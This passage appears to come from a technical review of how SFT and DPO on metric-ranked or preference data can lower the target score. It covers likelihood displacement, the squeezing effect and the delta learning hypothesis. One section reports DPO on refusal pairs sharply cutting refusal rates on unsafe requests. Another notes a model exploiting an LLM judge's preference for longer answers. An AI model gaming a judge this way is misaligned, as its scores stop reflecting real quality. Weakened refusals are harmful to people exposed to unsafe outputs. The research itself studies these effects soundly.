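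The researchers then made nine datasets by combining three quality levels of chosen translation (averaging 93.6, 95.8 and 98.2 on xCOMET-QE) with three of rejected translation (75.4, 84.5 and 92.2). The best results came from pairing chosen translations averaging 98.2 with rejected ones averaging 84.5, about 105 and 90 per cent of the starting model's quality. The model trained on this combination reached 89.58 into English and 92.87 out of English.

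Results were worse when the chosen translations were barely better than the model's own, when the rejected ones were very bad or nearly as good as the model's own, or when the gap in quality between chosen and rejected translations was very wide. Training on the dataset with the widest gap still raised the model's average score across language pairs from roughly 90 to 90.9, so in that case the poor choice of pairs only made the gain smaller.

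Later experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) match the earlier results for chosen responses but not for rejected ones. Benchmark results improved steadily as the chosen responses got better, but showed no steady pattern as the rejected responses changed. DPO also did about as well as further SFT on the chosen responses alone. These results come from separate benchmarks, so they do not show how the score used to rank the responses changed.

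### Newer cases in text

In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) trained models to write audio descriptions of slide-based lectures for blind and low-vision students. A description has to fit into a short pause in the lecturer's speech and still convey what is on the slide, and the researchers compiled 45 rules for doing this well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given video clips of the lectures, picked the preferred description in about 70 per cent of the preference pairs. Each remaining pair contained a description that followed the rules and one that broke them in one way.

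Nine SFT models then went through DPO, with results averaged over three random seeds. On 516 new lecture moments, all nine scored lower after DPO on chrF, on BERTScore (which compares the meaning of a description with that of a reference) and on an automatic check of the rules. For the text-only version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the rule score fell from 0.839 to 0.745. CLIPScore, which measures how well a description matches the image, rose for all nine.

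A GPT-5.5 judge that graded descriptions against the same rules also disagreed with the automatic check. On a smaller sample, its average score for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 5.37 out of 10 before DPO to 6.32 after. When two other AI judges compared the descriptions head to head, neither found a reliable difference.

None of these evaluators labelled the pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not score the finished models, so the experiment cannot show whether DPO raised or lowered the preference it was training on. The automatic rule check is the closest measure of this, because nearly a third of the pairs rewarded following the same rules, and its score fell every time. Gemini's labels were also noisy, as its preference flipped for 14.7 per cent of the pairs it judged when the two descriptions swapped places.

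*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using one metric throughout. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to answer financial questions by calling data tools over many steps. The reference solutions came from stronger models such as GPT-5.4. After SFT, they had the SFT model attempt new questions, scored its attempts against the reference solutions, and kept the pairs in which the reference scored higher, always using the reference as the chosen response and the model's attempt as the rejected one. They then evaluated the trained models with the same scoring rubric, which combines automatic measures with an LLM judge.

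| Measure | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the final answer (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |
| Correctness of the final answer (1–5) | 2.75 | 2.46 | 2.05 | 2.96 |
| Accuracy in choosing tools (0–1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Attempts with no final answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

DPO made the smaller 8B model slightly worse on every measure and the larger model much better at answering. The 8B model called more tools per question (7.0, up from 5.8) and often filled its context window before it reached an answer. Cao and colleagues conclude that it lacked the capacity to benefit from DPO.

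That may be right, but the two models also differed before DPO. After SFT, the 32B model failed to finish 44 per cent of its attempts, so DPO had an obvious fault to correct, while the 8B model had already mostly learned to finish. With only one model of each size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of this earlier difference.

*SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task* (Shiroma, 2025) reports a smaller fall in an English-to-Japanese system with 14 billion parameters. After SFT, Shiroma trained the model with SimPO, another variant of DPO that has no reference model. Each pair used the human translation as the chosen output and the SFT model's own translation as the rejected one, so the labels did not come from a metric. BLEU fell from 49.89 to 48.11, while the learned metric COMET-22 rose from 0.8368 to 0.8453.

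BLEU fell even though it rewards overlap with a human translation and every chosen example was a human translation. The drop was tiny compared with ALMA-13B's on the same kind of pairs. Shiroma used a learning rate of one millionth for this stage, a hundred times lower than the initial rate in the ALMA-13B runs. That could explain much of the difference, although the models and loss functions also differed.

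### Speech, images and other tasks

Speech gives some of the best evidence, because researchers can measure it automatically in several ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, trained three kinds of model to clean up damaged recordings. They sampled several outputs from each model and kept a pair only if one output beat the other on all four metrics, which covered sound quality, signal quality, content and the speaker's voice. They then used the same metrics to score the trained models.

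Across three test sets and three models, DPO raised 49 of the 54 reported scores. The five that fell all measured similarity to the original speaker's voice, and the largest drop was from 0.915 to 0.909. In four separate runs, one of the models was also trained on pairs labelled by a single metric. The labelling metric rose in all four, although some of the other metrics fell.

In another version of the experiment, the original clean recording was always the chosen side of the pair, so no metric picked the winners. The model collapsed. The margin between chosen and rejected grew enormously and the model ranked almost every pair correctly, as one would expect if it had learned to tell real recordings from its own output. SFT on the clean recordings brought only small gains before stalling, but it did not cause a collapse.

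Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, found a similar problem when they used real recordings as the chosen side of each preference pair for a model that reads text aloud. Their main test was word error rate, which measures how often a speech recogniser mishears the output, so lower is better. They had not used this metric to label the pairs. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ raised the error rate from 3.87 to 4.59 per cent, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it reached 29.78 per cent.

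Two other losses, which treat the chosen and rejected recordings separately instead of only comparing them, lowered the error rate slightly with the same recordings, to between 3.67 and 3.77 per cent. The recordings alone therefore cannot explain the damage. The recordings were also less useful as examples because converting them into the model's tokens removed most of their advantage in intelligibility.

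The evidence from images is more limited. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) used the learned metric ImageReward to label pairs of generated images. Results improved fastest when the score gap between paired images was widest, and slowly when it was narrowest. By contrast, *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows images becoming oversaturated or distorted as ordinary DPO training continues, but the evidence is a visual comparison rather than a score.

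DPO did help in *Sequent-Prover* (2026), where models wrote formal reasoning that a solver could check. It improved on SFT at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and at the largest size it raised the share of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points.

Two small experiments suggest that more preference pairs are not always better. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a classifier for polarising text, tested with F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. F1 is calculated over a whole set of answers, so it could not have been used to label individual pairs. The classifier's F1 rose from 0.7795 to 0.7889 with 330 filtered pairs but fell to 0.7637 with all 721. The larger set cut misses from 158 to 64 but doubled false alarms from 137 to 274.

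*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) evaluated sonnet continuation with chrF, but did not use chrF to label the preference pairs. DPO improved chrF by at most 0.28. With the largest set of pairs, the best score came at epoch 0 and was no higher than the score after SFT, and further training did not raise it.

### How common are falls?

There is no reliable estimate of how often the score falls, because few studies report the score of the metric that labelled their data, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that worked. In the available results, falls after SFT on metric-chosen data look uncommon and small. In the translation study, one of 22 scores fell, by about 1.6 points.

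Preference training usually raises the labelling metric when that metric is used to pick the winner from several candidates. All 14 translation scores from this setup rose, as did nearly all of the speech restoration scores. Most of the large falls happened when every chosen response came from an outside source, either human translations or real recordings. However, the 32B financial model improved when trained this way.

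But when a developer already has good reference answers, an easy and obvious way to build preference pairs is to use those answers as the chosen side and the model's own output as the rejected side, which requires no scoring. The score may therefore fall more often in practice than the studies of metric-labelled pairs suggest.

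## Why can fine-tuning on the best-scored responses lower the score?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate its examples, even if the model already writes better responses. A "preferred" or "best-scored" example is only better than the other candidates for the same prompt. If the model's own responses already score higher than these examples, learning to imitate the examples lowers its score.

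Suppose a model averages 69 on a prompt. A developer takes two responses scoring 55 and 65 from another model and fine-tunes the first model on the better one. The metric has ranked the two responses correctly, and the training loss falls as it should. But if the model learns to imitate the better response perfectly, it scores 65, 4 points lower than before.

The covariance formula for on-policy samples needs one more term to cover this case. If the candidates come from a source $q$, a perfect fit changes the average score by

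$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[m] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[m]\big) + \frac{\text{Cov}_q(w, m)}{\mathbb{E}_q[w]}.$$

The first term is the source's average score minus the model's, and the second is the gain from selection. Here the source averages 60, so the first term is −9, and picking the better response adds only 5. When the model writes its own candidates, the first term is zero, which is why the guarantee holds for on-policy data.

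Sampling more candidates per prompt would help. If the other model's scores followed a normal distribution around 60 with a standard deviation of 8, the best of two would average 64.5, the best of four 68.2 and the best of eight 71.4. The developer would need five candidates per prompt just to match the average score of the model being fine-tuned.

The SFT loss also has no term that holds the model near its starting point. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive the loss from an objective with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and show that the starting model's part of the loss becomes a constant with no effect on training. They suggest a lower learning rate as a simple substitute for the penalty. In one case, this raised a model's win rate on an instruction-following benchmark after a later round of DPO from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent.

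### Imitating a weaker source

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the imitation argument with a simple metric, the number of bold section headings in a response. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 headings before training, and trained it on responses with a fixed number of headings. They then counted the headings in its answers to held-out prompts, using the same metric to evaluate the model as they had used to order the data.

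| Training | Headings in the chosen response | Headings in the rejected response | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT raised the number of headings when the examples had more than the model's usual responses and lowered it when they had fewer. The direction of the change is consistent with imitation, but the size is not always. The model trained on examples with nine headings, for instance, wrote almost 25. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised the average to 81 because the model turned nearly every word into a heading, which scored very well on the metric but made the writing useless.

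The pattern also appeared with ordinary chat data. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs, and removed every response written by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5. The preference labels did not come from these benchmarks, so the results measure general ability, not the held-out score.

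In another test, they fine-tuned the open model Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on responses from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Fine-tuning raised its average benchmark score only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu, and stronger Qwen models produced larger gains.

In image generators, a more familiar case, the same preferred examples helped a weak model and hurt a strong one. *SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the newer, stronger SDXL before and after SFT on images that users had preferred in side-by-side comparisons. It used several metrics, including PickScore, a learned metric trained on an earlier version of the same dataset. Because people had chosen the training images, PickScore was closely related to the selection rule but not identical to it.

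| Test prompts | SD1.5 before | SD1.5 after SFT | SDXL before | SDXL after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 20.57 | 21.10 | 22.10 | 21.48 |
| PartiPrompts | 21.39 | 21.75 | 22.63 | 22.02 |
| HPDv2 | 20.84 | 21.57 | 22.78 | 22.24 |

With four other metrics included, SFT raised all 15 of SD1.5's scores and lowered 14 of SDXL's 15. Peng and colleagues point out that the training images came from a variant of SD1.5, from SD2.1 and from SDXL itself. These images are much better than SD1.5's usual output but not clearly better than SDXL's. The PickScore figures also support this explanation, because SFT shrank the gap between the two models by about two thirds or more on every set of prompts, as one would expect if both were moving toward the same training images.

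Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, found much the same when they scored released models. After SFT, PickScore rose from 20.54 to 21.18 for SD1.5 and fell from 21.87 to 21.48 for SDXL. Since the models were already public, this may be a second measurement of the same training runs.

### Why DPO can gain from pairs that hurt SFT

A weak response can still be useful for training when it is paired with a worse one. SFT trains the model to imitate everything in the chosen response, including its faults. DPO compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so faults that both share largely cancel out, and the model learns from their differences. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is the difference in quality.

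They prove a version of it for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a direction. The smaller the angle between that direction and the correct one, the more accurate the classifier. Two teachers label the data, and the student is trained to favour the better teacher's labels over the worse teacher's. This moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. Because the better teacher's direction is closer to the correct one, this difference has a component in the correct direction, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student.

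The difference also contains some of the teachers' errors, which could make the student worse if they matched its own. This is unlikely in a space with many dimensions, so most pairs of teachers improve the student, provided that training stops before the teachers' errors build up. A language model is far more complicated than this, and the theorem does not guarantee that DPO will improve one.

It did work at a practical scale, though. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with Tülu's official preference data, for which GPT-4o had ranked responses from much stronger models. In the Qwen pairs, the larger model's response was always the chosen one, and no metric was used to label them.

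### When the examples are good but the score still falls

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) report results in *How2Everything* that a weak source cannot explain. They used GPT-4.1 to extract 351,162 step-by-step procedures from 980,000 web pages, on topics from cooking to law. Each procedure has a goal, a list of resources and a reference set of steps. They kept 7,000 for testing and used others for training.

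An LLM judge compares a model's steps with the reference and checks for critical failures, which are omissions or errors that would prevent someone from achieving the goal. The score is the percentage of procedures with no critical failures. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 73,000 of GPT-5's judgements. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.5% of a test sample.

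Chang and colleagues fine-tuned six models for one pass over 100,000 of the web procedures, after removing close matches to the test set. The training examples were references taken from the web rather than selected by the judge. The experiment therefore shows how SFT affects a judge's score, but does not test training on the responses that judge scored highest.

| Model | Score before | Score after SFT | Change | Average length in tokens, before and after |
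|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 32.00 | 33.11 | +1.11 | 100 → 91 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 29.70 | 28.47 | −1.23 | 90 → 85 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 35.54 | 35.20 | −0.34 | 112 → 88 |
| Qwen3-8B Instruct | 35.34 | 32.45 | −2.89 | 99 → 84 |
| OLMo-3-7B base | 24.91 | 26.13 | +1.22 | 97 → 88 |
| OLMo-3-7B Instruct | 30.23 | 22.07 | −8.16 | 102 → 74 |

All three instruction-tuned models got worse, while two of the three base models improved slightly. Yet the references were good. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6 per cent of those in the test set as reasonable ways to achieve the goal. Because the judge scores responses against the reference, a model that could write the reference for every new goal would score far above 35. These models fell far short of reproducing the references on new goals, so the references' quality did not carry over to their responses.

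Chang and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between objectives. SFT raises the probability of one reference text per goal, but the judge accepts any procedure that works. Training can therefore make the model sound more like the reference while lowering the probability of its own valid procedures. The model may also mix steps from different procedures. For example, one recipe for a soft-boiled egg starts the egg in cold water and times it from the boil, while another puts it into boiling water for six minutes. A half-trained model that starts with the first recipe and ends with the timing from the second will overcook the egg, even though every step comes from a valid recipe.

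Shorter answers probably lowered the score too. After SFT, all six models wrote shorter procedures than before, and shorter than the references, which averaged 97 tokens in the test set. The judge tends to pass longer answers. For OLMo-3-7B Instruct, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with about 1.2 per cent higher odds of passing. Its answers shrank by 27 tokens, or about 28 per cent of the average reference. If the same relationship applied to this shortening, the score would have dropped from 30 to about 24, which is most of the actual fall to 22.

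The same calculation for Qwen3-8B Instruct predicts a fall of about 5 points, nearly twice the observed fall. The relationship is only a correlation, and shortening responses does not always lower the score this much. The Qwen3-8B base model's responses became 24 tokens shorter with almost no change in score.

Reinforcement learning with the same judge worked much better. It raised the score from 30.29 to 43.52 for Qwen3-4B, from 38.52 to 48.62 for Qwen3-8B and from 27.30 to 37.89 for OLMo-3-7B Think. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not used in this training, also scored the trained models higher, by 6.8 to 11.1 points. The models could evidently learn to score higher with the judge while writing procedures in their own words.

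Other differences between the runs confound this comparison with SFT, however. The reinforcement-learning runs used OLMo's Think model instead of Instruct, and Qwen3-8B reasoned before it answered. Their reward also included terms for format and length. Without the length term, Qwen3-8B scored 67.00, but its answers were 1.53 times as long as the references, so part of that higher score came from exploiting the judge's preference for length.

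### Copying how an answer looks

A model can learn a stronger model's style more easily than its knowledge. Suppose the best-scored answers to history questions all give exact dates, because the model that wrote them had learned the dates. SFT on these answers trains a smaller model to give exact dates. On a new question, it may now make up a date, whereas before it would have given the right century and scored higher.

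*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked with 240 training examples and often dropped significantly with more. With 1,920 examples, the results varied a lot depending on how well the model already knew the facts in them. The evidence is indirect because no metric selected this data, but a metric that scores detailed answers higher could easily select facts the model doesn't know.

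A fine-tuned model can carry the format of its training examples over to prompts where it is unsuitable. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on 9,600 question–answer pairs from each of two technical fields. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the researchers had not used a metric to select them. The models learned many of the new facts, but on IFEval, a test of following instructions, their median response length fell from 190 words to 20, and accuracy fell by 45 percentage points on average.

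One example prompt was to write a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, encouraging them to vote. Before training, the model wrote 155 words and followed the instruction. After training, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election.", which is not a letter and begins with a capital.

Most of the loss seems to have been in how the models responded. Accuracy barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Shi and colleagues scored from the probabilities of the answer options. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses shortened most tended to lose the most accuracy on the tests that required written answers. Shorter responses cannot be the whole explanation, because the models' compliance with instructions about length fell much less than their compliance with instructions about structure or specific content.

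Mixing in the original model's own answers to general instructions reduced the average decline over five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4. In a simpler version that used ordinary SFT on the extra answers, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's answers to the same prompts, so the source of the answers mattered even when their only purpose was to keep the model as it was.

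### Memorising a small set

With few examples, a model can lower the SFT loss by memorising them, which doesn't improve its responses to new prompts and may make other responses worse. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model did worse on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, after SFT than before it. The paper attributes this to a training set that was too small for an already strong model.

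*UniRL* (2025) gives a clearer sign of memorisation in a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. After SFT, the model did significantly worse than the original on questions about single objects, the only category where the training and test sets shared no object types. Reinforcement learning generalised better. In image generation, however, SFT did better than reinforcement learning with no noticeable overfitting, at least in the model that could be trained end to end.

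Fine-tuning a model on its own responses can also lower its score. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own greedy responses, without any selection, and its benchmark average fell from 63.9 to 62.7. They suggest that the model overfitted to those particular responses.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) finds that SFT works better when the examples resemble what the base model would write. But in its experiments, a base model was fine-tuned on maths solutions from stronger models, then wrote new solutions that were used to train another copy of the base model, and accuracy dropped sharply. The paper concludes that the examples also need to be diverse and of high quality.

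### When fine-tuning on selected responses works

SFT on high-scoring responses can still work, particularly when the model writes its own candidates. In the translation study, SFT on ALMA-13B's own high-scoring translations raised the model's score on the metric used to select them.

*BOND* (2024) works out exactly what the model should imitate in such a case. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of $y$ by

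$$n\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

Picking the best of four samples makes the median response half as likely and the very best responses nearly four times as likely. Training a model to match this distribution is called best-of-n distillation, and it makes a single response from the model roughly as good as the best of four from the original. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that further rounds can improve the model beyond that.

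*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) tested SFT on the best of 16 samples, using the small model Gemma 2B and competition mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model did better than the original when both could sample several answers and submit the best. Fine-tuning on all 16 samples, good and bad, also helped, so selection was not the only cause of the improvement. Because the test used best-of-n, it did not measure how much the average single answer improved.

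SFT can also work with examples from other sources if they suit the task. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in computer code, using pairs with a correct completion and a plausible wrong one from a frontier model. SFT on the correct completions alone did about as well as the best method that used both. Learning to write short answers was very harmful on IFEval, but it was useful here because a good completion has to stop where the gap ends.

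In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with DPO on pairs whose ratings differed more, then used SFT on the chosen responses from pairs with nearly equal ratings. On benchmarks scored by LLM judges, a different measure from the ratings used to label the pairs, this worked better than DPO alone, partly because SFT counteracted DPO's tendency to make responses too long.

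## Why can DPO make the preferred responses less likely?

SFT directly raises the probability of its training examples, whereas DPO only raises the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. That ratio can grow while both probabilities fall, as in the egg example of likelihood displacement. The lost probability moves to other responses, so the average score then depends on how well those responses score.

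### The loss depends only on the gap

Rearranging the DPO loss for one pair gives

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The second term is constant because the reference model never changes. The first term depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, so dividing both probabilities by ten leaves the loss unchanged.

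Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.30 each, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The metric scores the chosen response 90, the rejected one 40 and everything else 30. Training could produce either of these two models.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.693 | 51 |
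| First trained model | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.400 | 0.489 | 66 |
| Second trained model | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 | 36 |

Both trained models make the chosen response about 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. In the first model, all the probability that the rejected response lost went to the chosen one. In the second, the chosen response's probability fell by two thirds, and the average score fell by 15 points.

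As the rejected response becomes rare, tiny changes in its probability have large effects on the loss. In the second model, halving the rejected response's probability changes it by only 0.0005. To lower the loss by the same amount, the chosen response's probability would have to double, a change of 0.10. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that this imbalance lets the rejected response dominate training.

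### How one response pulls down another

The loss allows the chosen response to become less likely, and training can produce this outcome because a language model uses the same parameters for every response. A change that makes one response less likely can therefore do the same to another. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, a DPO step would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest alone, so the chosen response would always gain probability.

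Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which changing the parameters raises each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$. For a small step of size $\epsilon$, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \epsilon\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx \epsilon\left(g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right).$$

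Subtracting the second from the first gives $\epsilon\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step never narrows the gap. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. This happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently larger. For example, with $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$, the chosen log-probability falls by $\epsilon$ and the rejected one by $3\epsilon$.

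Chosen and rejected responses are often similar enough for this to matter. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated the gradients for test pairs from UltraFeedback, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. The product $g^+ \cdot g^-$ was positive for 71.4 per cent of pairs, so in those pairs the push against the rejected response also worked against the chosen one, though not always strongly enough to make it less likely. In one pair, both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist.

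Conflicting labels can also lower a response's probability. Kim and colleagues show that a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. A response that wins one comparison and loses several others therefore tends to become less likely.

### The CHES score

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave likelihood displacement its name and derived a way to predict which pairs cause it. Before a language model picks each token, it converts the text so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these embeddings over all the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

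$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To derive the score, Razin and colleagues treated the embeddings as parameters that training could adjust freely, and they set a group of mostly positive coefficients to one. Real models don't satisfy these assumptions, so the score needed testing.

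They ranked pairs by CHES, took sets of 512 pairs from five points along the ranking, and ran DPO separately on each set with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher CHES scores, and this predicted order held exactly for every model. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses, so two responses can be worded quite differently and still cause displacement.

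A longer rejected response tends to raise the CHES score, because the embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-adjusted version of the score to filter data.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

Razin and colleagues also found displacement in a very simple setting, with one prompt and one-token responses. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest average fall during training.

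| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen probability | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
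| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the chosen answer went to different spellings of it. When the two answers meant nearly the same thing, some of the lost probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

The model has a vector for each token, and a DPO step shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and one component of these vectors represents how negative a word is, with a value of 1.0 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1.0 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves −0.5, so the step makes the embedding less negative. This favours "Yes" and works against "No", the answer that training was supposed to encourage. The numbers are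 invented and real vectors have thousands of components, but Razin and colleagues prove that the tokens best aligned with this difference gain the most.

They then tested whether the same thing could happen in safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each model write two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a separate reward model, PairRM, to break ties. More than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals.

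DPO on these pairs should have made refusals more common, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. The rate fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The pairs came from the models themselves, so on-policy data did not prevent the problem.

This comes close to a fall in the held-out score, because refusal was the first criterion for labelling a response as preferred. However, PairRM decided most of the pairs, and the average PairRM score may have moved differently. Flaws in PairRM's rankings probably weren't the cause, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

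### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way DPO can lower the probability of good responses. This "squeezing effect" comes from how a model turns scores into probabilities.

The model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A training step that pushes one token down lowers its logit, but also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. This can raise the total enough that tokens with smaller increases end up less likely than before.

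The table shows one step of the same size applied to two different tokens.

| Token | Starting probability | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.749 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.126 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Token D had a probability of only 0.01, but pushing it down raised A's probability by 0.093. Nearly all of that increase came from B and C, which the step did not target. Pushing down A, which was already likely, spread its lost probability among the other three. The effect is therefore worst when the model would almost never write the rejected text. Off-policy responses are often that unlikely, and any rejected response becomes so after enough training.

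DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which should reduce the squeezing. With one-token responses to the same prompt, the two pushes cancel for every token outside the pair, so there is no squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis, explains why this cancellation weakens in longer text. Once the two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different words, so the pushes no longer act on the same distribution. In a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, probabilities became more concentrated on a few tokens after training on chosen and rejected sequences of equal length.

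DPO is supposed to make smaller updates as the gap grows, but with a low $\beta$ the updates shrink slowly. In the example that ended with an average score of 36, the rejected response became 300 times less likely, yet the update on that pair would still have 77 per cent of its original strength.

### Measurements in text, code and images

Ren and Sutherland trained small models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on two preference datasets and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The log-probability of this string of tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The string need not make sense, and they suggest that this concentration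 of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

The thesis also offers an explanation for why the chosen responses first gain probability and then lose it, as several studies report. Each chosen response gets a strong upward push from its own pair and a weak downward push from the rejected response in every other pair. The weak pushes grow as the rejected responses become less likely, and eventually outweigh the strong one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows this rise and fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses. *ACPO* (2026) shows it in a model that handles both images and text, where the implicit reward of the chosen responses dropped markedly after step 1,000.

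In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurements on models that write code. DPO lowered the probability of every type of response they tracked except the string of most probable tokens, and the chosen programs still became less likely when DPO followed SFT.

They also tested the code itself. In one experiment, they used Pylint, which detects poor coding practices, to build pairs in which the chosen program was free of such problems. They then measured the share of working programs that were clean, the same criterion they had used to label the pairs.

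| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
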